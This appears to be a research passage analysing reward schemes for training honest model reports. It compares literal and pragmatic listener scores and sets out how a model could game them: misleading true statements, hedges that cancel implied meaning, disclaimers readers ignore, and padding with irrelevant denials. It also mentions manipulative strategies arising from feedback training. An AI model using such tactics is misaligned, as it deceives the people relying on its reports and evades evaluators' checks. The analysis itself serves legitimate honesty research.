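If training penalises only negative scores, scoring with the literal listener L0 leaves misleading truths unpenalised. When every batch has failed, "all batches failed" and "some batches failed" are both true, so a model that gains anything from soothing reports, such as better user ratings, has no reason to choose "all". Penalising only the lies that a truth probe detects would create much the same incentive, except where the probe happens to flag a misleading answer.

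Rewarding the size of the score changes this, even with L0 as the reader:

| Report when every batch failed | L0 score | L1 score |
|---|---|---|
| "All batches failed" | +1.10 | +1.10 |
| "Some batches failed" | +0.41 | −0.29 |
| Advantage of "all" | 0.69 | 1.39 |

L0 now favours the candid report too, because it is more informative. For "some" to be the better choice, a competing reward for soothing words would have to exceed 0.69 under L0 and 1.39 under L1. So the common worry that training against L0 tolerates misleading truths applies fully to pass-or-fail rules, but only partly to rewards based on the full score.

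The main risk with L1 is excessive qualification. Under a pass-or-fail rule, a model could write "some batches failed, possibly all of them". A listener that takes the addition to cancel "not all" returns to L0's belief, and the score rises from −0.29 to +0.41. The manager still hasn't learned that every batch failed, although the model knew. A general notice that the report may omit important problems could also remove the penalty for leaving out the contaminated batch, if the modelled reader takes the notice seriously.

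Human readers may not attend equally to every sentence. The FTC warns that routine disclaimers may not correct a misleading message. In a case about the mouthwash Listerine, it found that denying absolute prevention and then promising fewer colds did not correct the false message that the product prevents colds. A model trained against an L1 that attends equally to every sentence could learn to add warnings that improve its score but that real managers skip.

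Rewarding the full score encourages padding with either reader. For example, a report might be able to mention a fault, deny it or say nothing. If the fault had a prior probability of 0.1 and didn't occur, denying it at α = 1 raises the L0 score by 0.105 compared with silence. The L1 score rises by only 0.021, because L1 already treats silence as evidence that nothing went wrong. Denying a hundred such independent faults would still raise the L1 score by about 2.1, which is more than the 1.39 difference between "all" and "some". The L0 score would rise by 10.5, so this reward encourages padding even more with L0. A length penalty would reduce the incentive, but too large a penalty would also discourage useful qualifications.

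Berger raises a broader objection to training on any test of a model's behaviour. Deception succeeds only if nobody recognises it, so training may reward a model for passing the test rather than for being honest. As evidence from a related setting, Berger cites a 2025 study by Marcus Williams and others in which models trained on user feedback developed manipulative strategies.

The objection is weaker when the scorer already knows the facts. In the factory, the evaluator can compare the reader's beliefs with the test results without having to notice the deception in the text. But she can do this only for claims she has thought to check, and a model could still learn the particular errors of the reader used to score it. Testing the trained model's reports on people who weren't involved in training, and on facts that the training score left out, would show whether the improvement extends beyond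 that reader.
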